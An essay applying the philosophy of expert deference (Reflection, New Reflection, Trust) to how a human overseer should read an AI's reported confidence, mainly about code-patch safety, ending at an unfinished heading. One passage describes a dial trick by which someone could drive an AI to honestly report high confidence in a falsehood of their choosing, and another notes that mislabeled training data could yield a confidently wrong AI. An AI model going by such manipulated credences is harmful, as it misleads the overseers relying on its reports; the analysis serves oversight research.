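The AI now reports that it is between 20% and 30% sure that the hand is at 20. Only the middle row fits, and in that row the hand is at 19 or 21. The overseer should therefore be certain that p is false, while Reflection requires a credence between 0.2 and 0.3. This conflict arises even though the AI is honest and coherent and its credence in p is right on average (½ × 1/60 + ¼ × 2/60 = 1/60, the overseer's own starting credence). A report of "at least 20%" wouldn't rule out p, because it also fits the hand being at 20.

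McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, objects that examples like this one depend on a badly designed expert. He contrasts Chloe with a doctor, also from Christensen's paper, who is 0.8 sure that a patient has hepatitis because 80% of patients with the same symptoms have it. The doctor will sometimes be wrong, but his errors are random, and nobody with the same evidence could do better. Chloe's error is systematic. Her credences peak at 21 only when the hand is at 21, so the hand is at 21 in every situation exactly like hers, and a credence of 0.3 is too low. McCutcheon argues that an ideal agent makes random errors but not systematic ones.

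Like Chloe, the AI in the table is badly calibrated. Every claim about the hand's position to which it gives ½ is true, and every claim to which it gives ¼ is false. Suppose instead that the AI's reading of the dial is noisy. It is correct half the time, one minute early a quarter of the time, and one minute late a quarter of the time. The AI gives ½ to the minute it reads and ¼ to each neighbour, so its credence that the hand is at 20 is ¼ exactly when it reads 19 or 21. The chance of such a reading is 2/60, and the chance of such a reading with the hand at 20 is 1/60 × ½, or 1/120. Dividing the second by the first gives ¼, the chance that the hand is at 20 given such a reading. An overseer who hears that this AI is "between 20% and 30%" sure the hand is at 20 should therefore be 25% sure, as Reflection requires.

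Christensen anticipated part of this. He grants that Chloe might in fact never misread the clock, but says she has no grounds for being certain of it, so she can't rule out that she has mistaken the look of 20 for the look of 21. McCutcheon answers that if only a hand at 21 could give her this evidence, then she does have the grounds. He also denies that she would always pick the right minute. Suppose she knows that someone rolled a 95-sided die to set the hand, in a way that made 24 much more likely than 21. The hand is at 21 and looks that way to her. When she combines her usual bell-shaped credences with the odds of the die, she is most confident in 22, although her evidence is supposed to occur only when the hand is at 21.

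McCutcheon seems right that the range report misleads because the AI's credences carry more information about the hand than the AI can use. The example still matters to an overseer, because a real AI isn't an ideal agent and we can't assume that all of its errors are random. An overseer who discovered that everything the AI called 25% likely was false should take "25%" to mean that the claim is false.

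### Why Reflection excludes modest experts

Elga's more general argument does not depend on the clock example. It concerns modest experts, which are less than certain that their own credences are the ones that deserve deference. An AI can be modest in two ways.

An AI may be unsure what its own credences are. The AI in the table must be unsure of them if it knows how they depend on the hand's position. If it also knew that its credences peaked at 20, it could deduce that the hand was at 20 and would be more than ½ sure of it. So it must be only ½ sure that its credences peak there. Tests of language models also give reason to doubt that they always know their own credences.

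An AI may also know its own credences but be unsure that it is the best source. In Elga's example, ground control warns Bill, an airline pilot, that there is a 99% chance that his air will soon be low on oxygen, which would make his degrees of belief slightly irrational without his noticing. By luck the air stays normal and Bill keeps thinking clearly, but he should still doubt that he is. Likewise, an operator might warn an AI that a faulty update has probably damaged its judgement. If the update was harmless, the AI's credences are as good as before, but the AI shouldn't be certain of that.

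McCutcheon rejects this too. If low oxygen would make Bill's credences irrational, then a perfectly rational Bill isn't in the same situation as an oxygen-starved one, and he can be certain that he is fine. On this view low oxygen could at most make Bill a noisier instrument, as worse eyesight would, and he could take that into account while remaining certain that his credences were ideal. Elga calls such certainty "desperate". An overseer doesn't have to settle this dispute about what perfect rationality involves, only consider whether the AI actually is certain, and an AI that has received such a warning may well not be.

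The proof that Reflection excludes modest experts takes only a few lines. Let ρ be one particular set of credences that the expert might turn out to have, and let "A = ρ" be the claim that these are the expert's credences. If you learn all of the expert's credences at once, Reflection requires you to adopt all of them, so for every claim q:

π(q | A = ρ) = ρ(q).

Suppose that an expert with the credences ρ would be only 0.8 sure that it is the expert, so that ρ(A = ρ) = 0.8. Since the rule covers every claim, it covers the claim that A = ρ:

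π(A = ρ | A = ρ) = ρ(A = ρ) = 0.8.

But the left-hand side is the probability of a claim given that same claim, which is 1. The same contradiction follows from any number below 1. So you can reflect an expert only if you are certain that it is immodest. Dorst and colleagues trace the conflict to David Lewis, who noticed it in 1980 in a rule for deferring to objective chance.

Elga shows that applying Reflection to one reported credence at a time, instead of to all of them together, rarely avoids the problem. Suppose the overseer thinks that the AI's credence in the claim "A = ρ" might be 0.20 or might be 0.21. The credences ρ include only one number for that claim, say 0.20. If the overseer learns that the AI's credence in it is 0.21, then the AI's credences are not ρ. As with the dial, the number itself shows that the claim is certainly false, but Reflection still requires the overseer to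 be 0.21 sure of it.

### New Reflection

Elga's repair keeps the idea behind Reflection, that someone who is certain which credences are the right ones should have them. He imagines a panel made up of Cassandra, Merlin and Sherlock, one of whom is the true expert. What should you think, supposing that it is Sherlock? You shouldn't simply copy Sherlock's credences, because Sherlock may be unsure who the expert is, and you, on this supposition, are not. You should adopt the credences that Sherlock would have on learning that he is the expert. Elga calls the resulting rule New Rational Reflection, and Dorst and colleagues shorten this to New Reflection:

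π(q | A = ρ) = ρ(q | A = ρ).

Only the right-hand side changes, where the expert now supposes what you are supposing. If the expert was already certain that it was the expert, the extra supposition makes no difference, and New Reflection is the same as the old rule. McCutcheon holds that perfectly rational agents are always certain of this, and therefore thinks New Reflection adds nothing for them.

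Reflection and New Reflection can differ enough to put an overseer's credence outside the range an AI reported. Suppose the overseer has two AI reviewers and wants to defer to whichever is better at judging this kind of code. Reviewer 1 has run its own tests on the patch, and they passed. It is 0.8 sure that it is the better reviewer. If it is, it thinks the patch is 0.9 likely to be safe, and if it isn't, only 0.4. Its credence in "safe" is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, and it can truthfully report "between 75% and 85%". The overseer now learns that reviewer 1 is the better one, and also learns its credences. Reflection gives the overseer a credence of 0.80, but New Reflection gives 0.90, because reviewer 1 would be that sure if it knew what the overseer knows. The 0.90 seems right, because the 0.80 allows for reviewer 1 being the worse reviewer, which the overseer has ruled out.

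New Reflection also explains why your attitude to the unmarked clock is reasonable. Elga compares you with Pangloss, who is 99% confident that the next round of peace talks will succeed. Pangloss admits that he is often overconfident about good outcomes and never underconfident, so he too holds that 99% is definitely not too low and is probably too high. Suppose he thinks that the rational credence is either 99% or 66%. To be 99% confident overall, he must be nearly 99% sure of success even on the supposition that the rational credence is 66%. That is unreasonable, since the fact that the evidence supports 66% implies nothing about the talks. But you are right to be certain of H on the supposition that 66% is the rational credence in H, because 66% is rational only if the clock reads 12:16 or 12:18, and H is true either way.

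The dial case works the same way. Suppose the overseer learns that the AI's credences are centred on 19, with ¼ for 20. An AI that knew this about itself could infer that the hand was at 19, and would drop its credence in 20 to zero. Under New Reflection, the overseer's credence in 20 should also be zero.

### Experts and gurus

The rule has a predecessor in an earlier paper of Elga's about advice. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, distinguishes two ways of deferring to an advisor. You treat a weather forecaster as an expert if you simply adopt her probability for rain. This makes sense only if you defer both to her judgement and to her information. But suppose that you have been secretly seeding the clouds, and you are sure that the forecaster, who doesn't know this, puts the chance of rain at 5%. You shouldn't copy her 5%, and you shouldn't ignore her either. You should adopt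 the probability she would have if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls this treating her as a guru:

π(q | A = ρ) = ρ(q | X),

where X is whatever relevant information you have and she lacks.

New Reflection has the same structure as the guru rule. The information X that a modest expert lacks is that it is the expert. The guru rule also handles forgetting better than van Fraassen's reply did. You know what you ate this morning but will have forgotten it in a year, so you should believe what your future self would believe if reminded of it. Similarly, if an AI has lost the security requirements for a patch and its overseer still has them, the overseer can ask what the AI would think of the patch if it had them. Often the overseer can find out by giving the AI the requirements again and repeating the question.

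Reflection needs a further fix for cases where you lose track of time. Suppose you are waiting for a train without a watch. You are 50% confident that it will ever come, and you know that if it does, it will come in exactly an hour. After 55 minutes you will be less confident, perhaps 40%, because for all you know the hour has already passed without a train. You can foresee this drop, but it gives you no reason to lower your confidence now. Elga's fix is to match your confidence now to the confidence you would have then if you also knew that exactly 55 minutes had passed.

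Elga thinks people should rarely defer this completely. If your forecaster became confident that it would rain aubergines tomorrow, you would conclude that she had gone mad. Even a perfect advisor doesn't deserve absolute trust, because you can't be certain of your own ability to recognise good advisors. The guru rule corrects for what an advisor doesn't know, but not for bad judgement.

### The anti-expert

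New Reflection has its own weakness, which Dorst and colleagues show with an example from Dorst. There are two possible worlds, and the expert gives a credence of 0.2 to whichever one is actual. The AI that is always 0.8 confident of the wrong verdict on a patch is such an expert. Suppose again that the overseer knows this about the AI and starts out 50% sure that the patch is safe.

This overseer satisfies New Reflection. Suppose the AI's credence in "safe" is 0.2. Then the patch is certainly safe, so the overseer's credence in "safe", given that supposition, is 1. If the AI learned that it had the credences that go with a safe patch, it would also be certain that the patch was safe, so its credence given the same supposition is 1 too. The two also match if the AI's credence is 0.8. But no one would say the overseer defers to this AI. If the overseer let the AI choose sides in a bet that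 pays 1 for the right verdict and costs 1 for the wrong one, the AI would choose wrongly every time and lose 1. The overseer could break even on average by always picking the same side.

By contrast, a modest expert can be good. One such expert is 0.9 sure that the patch is safe when it is safe, and 0.8 sure that it is unsafe when it is unsafe. In both cases it gives the truth more credence than an overseer at 50% does. New Reflection has exactly the same consequences for this expert as for the anti-expert, because either one would become certain of the truth on learning its own credences.

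The problem arises because New Reflection is equivalent to applying the old Reflection rule to the informed expert, meaning the expert after someone has told it that it is the expert. New Reflection puts almost no constraint on how you respond to the credences the expert has now, before it is told this, and those are the credences an AI reports.

The anti-expert is an artificial case, and Dorst and colleagues accept that for some experts, such as objective chance, there may be a general reason why nothing like it can occur. An overseer has no such reason to rule it out for an AI. If someone swapped the labels "safe" and "unsafe" in an AI's training data, the AI could well end up confident of the wrong verdict most of the time. New Reflection would count the AI as trustworthy as long as it would recognize its mistake on learning its own credences.

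In *New Rational Reflection and Internalism about Rationality*, Lasonen-Aarnio (2015) makes the opposite complaint, that New Reflection demands too much. She argues that an intuitive motivation for it fails, that it faces counterexamples, and that it restricts which situations a thinker could be in. She also thinks that such rules account for some kinds of uncertainty about what is rational but ignore others.

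Dorst and colleagues agree with Elga that deferring to an expert requires New Reflection, because if you violate it, there is some bet that the expert's credences recommend and that you would expect to lose. They object only that following the rule isn't enough. An overseer who follows it has a good reason to end up outside a range that a modest AI reports, but no guarantee yet that "90% sure it is safe" counts in favour of the patch.

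## Trusting "at least this confident"

Reflection rules out modest experts, and New Reflection lets in anti-experts. Dorst proposes keeping the simple idea of adopting what the expert reports, but only for threshold reports. The expert in Dorst's argument is the set of credences that your own evidence supports, whatever those are. The argument also applies to an AI if its premises are true of that AI.

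Dorst wants a rule that allows modesty because immodest people have no reason to listen to anyone else. Suppose you and an equally capable colleague study the same evidence, and you become confident of something the colleague doubts. If you were certain that the evidence supports your confidence, you would conclude that the colleague had misread it and ignore the disagreement. You can take the disagreement seriously only if you are unsure what the evidence supports. The same goes for two copies of an AI that review one patch and reach different verdicts.

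### The argument

The argument has two premises. The first, which is the idea behind New Reflection, is that if you learn something the expert doesn't know, you should react to it as the expert would. The second is that a claim is more likely to be true when the expert is more confident of it.

These premises explain why a range report can count against a claim. Suppose an AI's credence that a patch is safe is 0.5, but the AI doesn't know this and thinks its credence might be either 0.5 or 1. Its credence is then an average of the credence it would have after learning it was at 0.5 and the credence it would have after learning it was at 1. If its credences track the truth, learning it was at 0.5 would leave it less confident than learning it was at 1, and so less than 0.5 confident. An overseer who learns that the AI's credence is 0.5 should also be less than 0.5 confident that the patch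 is safe. Learning that the credence is between 0.5 and 0.8 has the same effect, because that also rules out 1.

A threshold report can't do this. Suppose that learning A(p) ≥ 0.7 made p less likely. Learning A(p) < 0.7 would then have to make p more likely, since your starting credence is an average of the two. The patch would be more likely to be safe when the AI was less confident of it, and the AI's credences wouldn't track the truth. So learning that its credence is at least 0.7 can't make the AI less confident. It was at least 0.7 sure to begin with, so it is still at least 0.7 sure afterwards. You should react as it would, so you should be at least 0.7 sure as well. In general, this gives Simple Trust:

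π(p | A(p) ≥ t) ≥ t.

Because a ceiling on p is a floor under not-p, a mirror rule for "at most" follows:

π(p | A(p) ≤ s) ≤ s.

You should also be able to go on trusting an expert after learning something else, so Dorst extends the rule to the expert's conditional credences. The result is Trust:

π(p | q and A(p | q) ≥ t) ≥ t.

For example, an AI may be at least 90% sure that a patch is safe, supposing nobody has changed the database. An overseer who learns this, and also learns that nobody has changed the database, should be at least 90% sure that the patch is safe.

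### The Imani case

In Dorst's main example, one of two people is the expert. Imani is certain that she is. Her colleague is modest and 50% sure that it's Imani. Suppose that you, the overseer, are also 50% sure that it's Imani, and you then learn something about the expert's credence in "Imani is the expert". That credence is 1 if the expert is Imani and 0.5 if it is her colleague.

| What you learn about the expert's credence | Who the expert could be | Your new credence that it is Imani |
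|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 | Either | 0.5 |
| At least 0.7 | Imani | 1 |
| At most 0.8 | Her colleague | 0 |
| Between 0.5 and 0.8 | Her colleague | 0 |

Simple Trust and its mirror rule get the first three rows right. In the last row, Reflection would require a credence between 0.5 and 0.8, but you should be certain that the expert isn't Imani.

The same pattern can occur with claims that aren't about who the expert is. One of Dorst's appendices discusses a person who can tell that a real painting is real but can't tell that a fake is fake. Suppose an AI with the same limitation checks files, half of which are forged. The AI is certain that a genuine file is genuine, and 50% sure that a forged file is genuine. An overseer who knows this and learns that the AI is at least 70% sure a file is genuine should be certain that it is. If the overseer instead learns that the AI is between 50% and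 80% sure, they should be certain that the file is forged. The AI can't draw that conclusion itself because it doesn't know its own credence.

A range can also understate how confident you should be. Dorst describes an expert that gives a credence of 0.6 to whichever of two possibilities is actual. If such an AI is between 55% and 65% sure that a patch is safe, you should be certain the patch is safe, which puts you above the range. Learning that the AI is at least 55% sure should also make you certain, but that is consistent with being at least 55% sure yourself.

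Unlike Reflection, Simple Trust also lets your credence before a report differ from the average of the credences you expect the expert to have. In the Imani case that average is 0.75, but your own credence is 0.5. Dorst (2018), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, explains why this is reasonable, using a similar pair in which Selena is 0.9 sure that she is the rational one and you are 0.5 sure that she is. If "Selena is rational" is true, the rational credence in it is 0.9, which is 0.1 too low, and if it is false, the rational credence is 0.5, which is 0.5 too high. The rational credence is therefore too high on average, so you shouldn't aim to match it.

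### Why two safe reports can be unsafe together

It can be safe to go along with either of two minimums when you learn only that one, but unsafe to go along with both when you learn them together. So the policy of accepting "at least" but not "between" is consistent, even though a range is just two minimums. Suppose someone rolls a fair die, and consider the claim that it shows 1 or 2, which has a probability of 1/3. Learning only that it shows 1 or 3 raises the probability to 1/2, and so does learning only that it shows 2 or 3. But if you learn both, the die must show 3, and the claim is false.

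An overseer can't get around this by taking in the two halves of a range one at a time and applying the rule at each step. Suppose you have learned that the expert's credence that Imani is the expert is at most 0.8. Under Trust, you can keep relying on the minimum of 0.5 only if the expert would still be at least 0.5 sure after learning what you have just learned. But if Imani's colleague learned that the expert's credence is at most 0.8, the colleague would realise that the expert isn't Imani and drop from at least 0.5 to 0.

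So the overseer's policy can be consistent. Range reports are still useful. In the example about forged files, the overseer learns more from "between 50% and 80%" than from "at least 50%", and should respond to the range by becoming certain that the file is forged. But the overseer can't adopt the numbers in the range as their own confidence.

### When Trust covers ranges

In some cases, Trust does require you to end up inside the range. The simplest case is when you were already certain that the expert's credence was there. Learning either bound then gives you no new information, so your current credence must already lie between them.

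Let r be the claim that A(p), the AI's credence in p, is between 0.6 and 0.7. The more important case is when you are certain that, if r is true, the AI is certain of r. Then if r is true, supposing r doesn't change any of the AI's credences, so A(p | r) equals A(p) and is also between 0.6 and 0.7. Learning r therefore gives you both bounds, and Trust puts your own credence in p between them.

This limits how far an overseer can take the policy of refusing ranges. An overseer who trusts one particular AI on every question, and is certain that it always knows its own credences, must accept its range reports too. The overseer can refuse them only if it has some doubt about whether the AI knows its own credences, or if it is deferring to an expert under a description, such as "whichever of these two reviewers is better", that the expert may not know it fits. An overseer can look for evidence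 that the AI doesn't know its own credences by showing it its own report and asking the question again. If seeing the report is the only reason the AI's credence changes, the AI wasn't certain what its credence was.

### A guidebook and a compass

Dorst divides Trust into two requirements, Reaction and Reliance. Reaction treats an expert as a guidebook, which tells you which way to go once you know where you are. It requires that whenever you learn something, you can react to it as you know the expert would. Reliance treats the expert as a compass, which points towards something you want to find. It requires that learning the expert is at least t sure of a claim never makes you less sure of that claim. Anyone who satisfies Trust satisfies both requirements, and Dorst proves the converse for an expert assessing its own credences.

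The anti-expert, which is always 0.8 confident of the wrong verdict, is a good guidebook but a bad compass. The reverse is also possible. The numbers below come from an example that Dorst and colleagues give without a story.

| The patch | Overseer's credence that this is the case | AI's credence that the patch is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Unsafe, with a bug that the AI misses | 0.1 | 0.9 |
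| Unsafe, with a bug that the AI half notices | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If the overseer learns that the AI is at least 90% sure that the patch is safe, only the top two rows remain, and the overseer's new credence should be 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The report is good evidence that the patch is safe, but Simple Trust requires a credence of at least 0.9.

This AI nevertheless has a better (lower) expected squared-distance score than its overseer. The overseer's credence of 0.4 has an expected score of 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24, and the AI's expected score is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.165. But the overseer does better on some other measures. For example, if the penalty is 0.85 for a credence above 0.85 in a false claim and 0.15 for a credence below 0.85 in a true claim, the AI's expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085 and the overseer's is 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06.

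Dorst and colleagues use a theorem from Levinstein that you have Simple Trust in an expert exactly when you expect the expert to be at least as accurate as you on every reasonable measure. A measure is reasonable if it rewards being closer to the truth and if anyone would expect their own credence to score best on it. So an overseer who knows that an AI has a better average score than people do doesn't yet have enough reason to adopt the minimum confidence levels it states.

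Simple Trust also sets a minimum for an overseer who is unsure of the AI's credence. If you are at least s sure that the AI is at least t sure of p, you must be at least s × t sure of p, because p has a probability of at least t in the cases where the AI is that confident. Dorst shows that no higher minimum holds in general. This minimum applies even when the AI's words may misstate its credence. If the AI says it is "at least 90%" sure that the patch is safe, and you are 0.9 sure that it really is that confident, you should be at least 0.81 sure that the patch is safe, provided you still trust the AI's credences.

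The same bound can show that you trust an AI less than you thought. Suppose you expect that, for 95 out of every 100 patches, the AI will be at least 90% sure the patch is safe. If you satisfy Simple Trust, you must expect at least 85.5% of the patches to be safe. If you know that only 70% of this team's patches are safe, you can't consistently trust the AI's minimums.

### Being sure that you are sure

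Simple Trust is hardest to accept at the top of the scale. With t = 1, an overseer has to be certain of whatever the AI is certain of. This requires being certain in advance that the AI is never certain of a falsehood. An overseer normally shouldn't be that sure, so a sensible one would stop applying the rule at some threshold below 1.

Dorst proves that if an expert trusts its own credences, then whenever it is sure of something, it is sure that it is sure. Imagine an AI that is certain the tests passed but isn't certain that it is certain. If it supposes that its credence is below 1, it is still certain that the tests passed, because it is certain of that whatever else it supposes. But the mirror rule would require its credence to be below 1 on this supposition. Dorst and colleagues find that an expert must meet the same condition for you to prefer its credences to your own for every decision.

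This condition allows an expert to be modest, because an expert that is unsure of something doesn't have to be sure that it is unsure. The AI that checks files meets this condition. When a file is genuine, the AI is sure of that and sure that it is sure. When a file is forged, the AI is unsure whether the file is genuine and unsure whether it is unsure.

### The clock again

The unmarked clock is a harder test. Suppose an AI looks at the dial and gives a credence of 1/3 to the minute the hand is at and to each minute next to it. If the hand is at 20, the AI is certain that the minute is 19, 20 or 21. But it thinks the hand might be at 21, and if it were, the AI would think the minute might be 22. So the AI is certain that the minute is 19, 20 or 21 without being certain that it is certain.

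Suppose the claim is that the minute is even. If the hand is at 20, the AI gives 1/3 to 20 and a total of 2/3 to 19 and 21, so it is 1/3 sure that the minute is even. If the hand is at 21, it is 2/3 sure. The AI is therefore 2/3 sure that the minute is even exactly when the minute is odd. An overseer who knows this and learns that the AI is at least 60% sure that the minute is even should be certain that it is odd. Simple Trust fails for this threshold report as completely as Reflection failed for a range.

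The failure depends on the weights. If the AI gives ½ to the actual minute and ¼ to each neighbour, an overseer who thinks all 60 minutes equally likely can accept every threshold report about the hand's position. The AI can't be more than ½ sure of a false claim, since it gives ½ to the actual minute. It is exactly ½ sure of a false claim only when the claim is true of both neighbouring minutes, and there are never more positions where this happens than positions where the claim is true. So when the AI is at least ½ sure of something, the chance that it is true is at least ½, and a similar count covers lower thresholds. With weights of 1/3 each, the two neighbours together get 2/3, so the AI can be 2/3 sure of a false claim.

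Someone could exploit an AI that handles evidence like this. *Updating for Externalists*, a set of slides, describes a trick that Salow devised. A friend who knows whether you are popular sets the hand of a dial to 2 if you are, and tosses a coin to set it to 1 or 3 if you aren't. When you glance at the dial, you can rule out only positions more than a minute from the actual one. If you are popular, the hand is at 2, you can't rule anything out, and your credence stays at, say, ½. If you aren't, the hand is at 1 or 3, you rule out the far position, and your credence that you are popular rises to 2/3. Each further round doubles the odds, giving 4/5, then 8/9, then 16/17, so after four rounds you are about 94% sure that you are popular when you aren't. An AI that read dials in this way could truthfully report "at least 90%" confidence in a falsehood that somebody else had chosen. If it noticed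 that its confidence had risen, it would know that the claim was false, so the trick works only on an AI that can't keep track of its own credences.

### Can evidence point the wrong way?

Dorst grants that natural models of the clock lead to results like these, and concludes that the models are wrong about what evidence supports. On this view, you can never be certain that your evidence points the wrong way. If you could, someone who wanted the truth or wanted to win bets would have no reason to follow the evidence. For example, someone who followed it when betting on whether the minute is even would lose every time, even though they could always refuse to bet. Being rational can also leave you worse off when somebody punishes you for it, such as by emptying your bank account. But nobody is punishing you in the betting case, where Dorst's point is that you lose because being rational leads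 you to pick the worst option available.

One objection is that God could arrange for the rational credence in some claim to be high exactly when the claim is false, and then tell you so. Dorst replies that this describes the credence that was rational before the announcement. The announcement gives you new evidence, and the credence that is rational given that evidence can still be a good guide to whether the claim is true.

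Others accept that these levels can differ. Williamson (2014) argues that some sceptical claims can look more plausible than they should if we neglect the possibility of knowing something when it is very improbable that we know it. The state of the AI looking at the clock also resembles epistemic akrasia, which is believing something while also believing that it is irrational to believe it. When the hand is at 21, the AI is 2/3 sure that the minute is even, and 2/3 sure that its evidence supports a credence of only 1/3 in that claim. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio point out in *The Rationality of Epistemic Akrasia* that rational akrasia would have to involve a rational false belief. But most of those who think akrasia is irrational accept that rational beliefs can be false, so they need another argument against it.

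*Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* distinguishes random from systematic errors, which allows a middle position. If the AI read the dial correctly, a minute early and a minute late 1/3 of the time each, matching its weights, it would be right 2/3 of the time when it was 2/3 sure the minute was even. An overseer could then adopt both this AI's minimums and its exact credences.

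### Does anything guarantee this for an AI?

Even if Dorst is right about what evidence can support, an overseer still needs to know that the AI's credences are the ones its evidence supports, and Dorst's argument can't establish that. Dorst and colleagues raise a similar question about every expert, such as what feature of objective chances explains why they meet the conditions for deference.

An AI can fail without errors as odd as being wrong about every even minute. Suppose the AI that checks files is given ten, each with an independent 50% chance of being forged, and it checks them separately and multiplies its credences. It is certain that each genuine file is genuine and 50% sure that each forged file is genuine, so its credence that all ten are genuine is 1 if none are forged, ½ if one is, ¼ if two are, and so on. If it reports that it is at least 50% sure that all ten are genuine,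 then at most one is forged. That leaves eleven equally likely cases, one with no forgeries and ten with exactly one, so the overseer should be only 1/11 sure that all ten are genuine.

Dorst considers a version of this case with two paintings and argues that evidence can't have this structure. Suppose only the first painting is real. You can tell that it is real, but you can't rule out that both are. You should therefore be certain that if only one is real, it is the first. If you are right to be certain of this, it is also true in the possibility where both are real. But the same reasoning, starting from the case where only the second painting is real, implies that in that same possibility, if only one is real, it is the second. These conditionals contradict each other, so Dorst concludes that there must be several ways for both paintings to be real, which differ in which painting you have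 stronger evidence about.

That may be a good argument about evidence, but an AI need not follow it, and multiplying credences for separate files is natural. The overseer would also struggle to notice the problem from the AI's excellent record on single files. Every file that this AI is at least 70% sure about is genuine, and half of all the files are genuine, as "at least 50%" requires. The overseer would find the failure only by separately checking the AI's claims about whole batches of files.

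## An AI trusted on some questions only

The AI that checks files deserves trust about each file individually but not about a whole batch. Philosophers call this limited trust local deference, and trust on every question global deference. Most real deference is local. In an example from Dorst and colleagues, you defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out the bananas you bought last weekend. Likewise, an overseer might trust an AI about whether patches are safe but ignore its opinion on which programmer to promote.

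In the cases so far, an overseer could accept minimums ("at least 90% sure") while refusing ranges ("between 60% and 70%") only if the expert might not know its own credences, or might not know that it was the expert. An overseer who trusts an AI on some questions only (local deference) can do the same even if the AI has neither doubt.

### Trust on every question

Suppose an AI is always certain of its own credences, and the overseer trusts it on every question. The overseer must then accept its range reports too, and Simple Trust alone is enough to prove it. Let r again be the claim that the AI's credence in p, "the patch is safe", is between 0.6 and 0.7. Now consider the compound claim "p and r": the patch is safe, and the AI is between 60% and 70% sure that it is. If r is true, the AI is certain of r, so its credence in the compound claim equals its credence in p, which is at least 0.6.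 If r is false, the AI is certain of that too, and its credence in the compound claim is 0. The AI is therefore at least 60% sure of "p and r" exactly when r is true, and a threshold report about the compound claim carries the same information as the range report about p. Simple Trust requires:

π(p and r | A(p and r) ≥ 0.6) ≥ 0.6, which amounts to π(p | r) ≥ 0.6.

The AI is also at least 30% sure of "not-p and r" exactly when r is true, so π(not-p | r) ≥ 0.3, which means π(p | r) ≤ 0.7. The same argument works for any range. When the range is a single number, it gives van Fraassen's exact rule.

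Dorst and colleagues reach the same result differently, through New Reflection. Suppose the overseer learns that the AI's credences are ρ, and let s be the AI's credence in q supposing that A = ρ. Then s is a known number, so this conditional credence is both at least s and at most s, and by Trust the overseer's credence in q must be exactly s. This is New Reflection, which is the same as Reflection for an AI that is certain of its own credences.

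Both proofs assume that the overseer trusts the AI on claims that combine the patch with the AI's own credences. They don't apply if the overseer trusts the AI only about whether patches are safe.

### Four kinds of patch

Dorst and colleagues give a case with four possible worlds in which the two kinds of report differ. Suppose a patch can be one of four kinds, which the overseer thinks equally likely.

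| The patch | Overseer's credence that this is the case | AI's credence that the patch is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly safe | 1/4 | 1 |
| Hard to judge, and safe | 1/4 | 0.6 |
| Hard to judge, and unsafe | 1/4 | 0.6 |
| Plainly unsafe | 1/4 | 0 |

The AI always knows which of the three credences it has. If the overseer learns that the AI's credence is exactly 0.6, the two middle rows remain, and the overseer's new credence is 1/2. If the overseer learns that it is at least 0.6, the top three rows remain, and the new credence is 2/3. If the overseer learns that it is at most 0.6, the bottom three remain, and the new credence is 1/3. The overseer's new credence satisfies every minimum or maximum the AI states about the patch's safety, but "between 55% and 65%" leaves the overseer at 50%, outside the stated range.

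The overseer and the AI disagree about hard patches. The AI thinks 60% of them are safe, and the overseer thinks half are. An overseer who learns that the AI is 60% sure a patch is safe knows the patch is hard and uses their own estimate instead. If the AI says only "at least 60%", the overseer can't tell whether the patch is hard, because the statement also covers plainly safe patches, which make up for the AI's optimism about the hard ones.

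The overseer can't trust the AI this way on every question. Whenever a patch is hard to judge, the AI is 60% sure of the compound claim "the patch is safe and hard to judge". An overseer who learns that the AI is at least 60% sure of that claim should be only 50% sure of it, so Simple Trust fails for that claim.

The overseer knows better than the AI how reliable the AI's 60% is, which may seem odd. *Local Trust*, an online essay on this theory, describes a similar case about a weather forecaster, and a reply to a reader's comment beneath it accepts the oddity. The forecaster can be an expert on rain without being an expert on the quality of her own opinions.

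The word "local" has another meaning in this literature. Gallow, in *Local and Global Deference*, calls deference local if you adopt the expert's credence in one claim at a time, and global if you adopt all its credences together, but both kinds cover every claim. Gallow proves that the two differ only for one odd family of experts. In the simplest example, which comes from Gaifman, there are three possible worlds in a ring, and the expert always splits its credence evenly between the actual world and the next one around the ring. If you think the three worlds equally likely, you can adopt this expert's credence in any single claim, but the expert is modest and you can't adopt all its credences at once. Elga had found that adopting credences one at a time rarely rescues Reflection, and Gallow's theorem identifies the exceptions. Even these fail if the expert also has an opinion about an unrelated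 coin toss.

### A record of 1,000 claims

An overseer who keeps a record of the AI's past claims can check its stated minimums and ranges directly. Here is an invented record for an AI that reports its credences honestly and uses only four levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Claims | True | Share true | Share true at this level or above | Share true at this level or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
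| 0.95 | 400 | 388 | 97% | 97% | 59.4% |
| 0.75 | 200 | 136 | 68% | 87.3% | 34.3% |
| 0.25 | 200 | 64 | 32% | 73.5% | 17.5% |
| 0.05 | 200 | 6 | 3% | 59.4% | 3% |

Suppose the overseer expects new claims to follow the same pattern. The overseer can then safely adopt every minimum, because each figure in the fifth column is at least as high as the stated confidence. Every maximum is safe too, because each figure in the last column is at least as low as the stated confidence. But if the AI reports that it is "between 70% and 80%" sure, the overseer should be 68% sure, which is below the range. If it reports "between 20% and 30%", the overseer should be 32% sure, which is above the range.

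The claims together still meet the 75% minimum because the very confident ones make up for the middling ones. At 75%, the 400 claims in the top row would need 300 true ones, and they have 388, a surplus of 88. The 200 claims in the second row would need 150 and have 136, a shortfall of 14. That is an average shortfall of 0.07 per claim, so the top row's surplus could offset about 1,257 such claims before overall accuracy fell below 75%.

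Alice, the forecaster in *Local Trust*, is certain of rain 1/15 of the time and is then always right. She is 75% confident 1/3 of the time, and it then rains 70% of the time. When she is at least 75% confident, the chance of rain is therefore (1/15 + 0.7/3) / (1/15 + 1/3), which is exactly 75%. If it rained on only 69% of the days when she is 75% confident, that chance would fall below 75%, and you could no longer be at least 75% confident just because she is.

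A minimum can fail when the mix of claims changes, even if the AI stays just as accurate at each level of confidence. Suppose a team starts sending the AI harder work, and the AI is 0.95 sure of only 10 claims and 0.75 sure of 200. About 146 of those 210 claims will be true, or 69%, so "at least 75%" is no longer safe to adopt. A similar problem arises when software automatically approves every patch that the AI is at least 90% sure of and sends the rest to the overseer. For the patches that reach the overseer, "at least 70%" means "between 70% and 90%", and only 68% of them are safe. An AI that picked its own threshold for each report could cause the same problem.

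### Letting the AI place the bets

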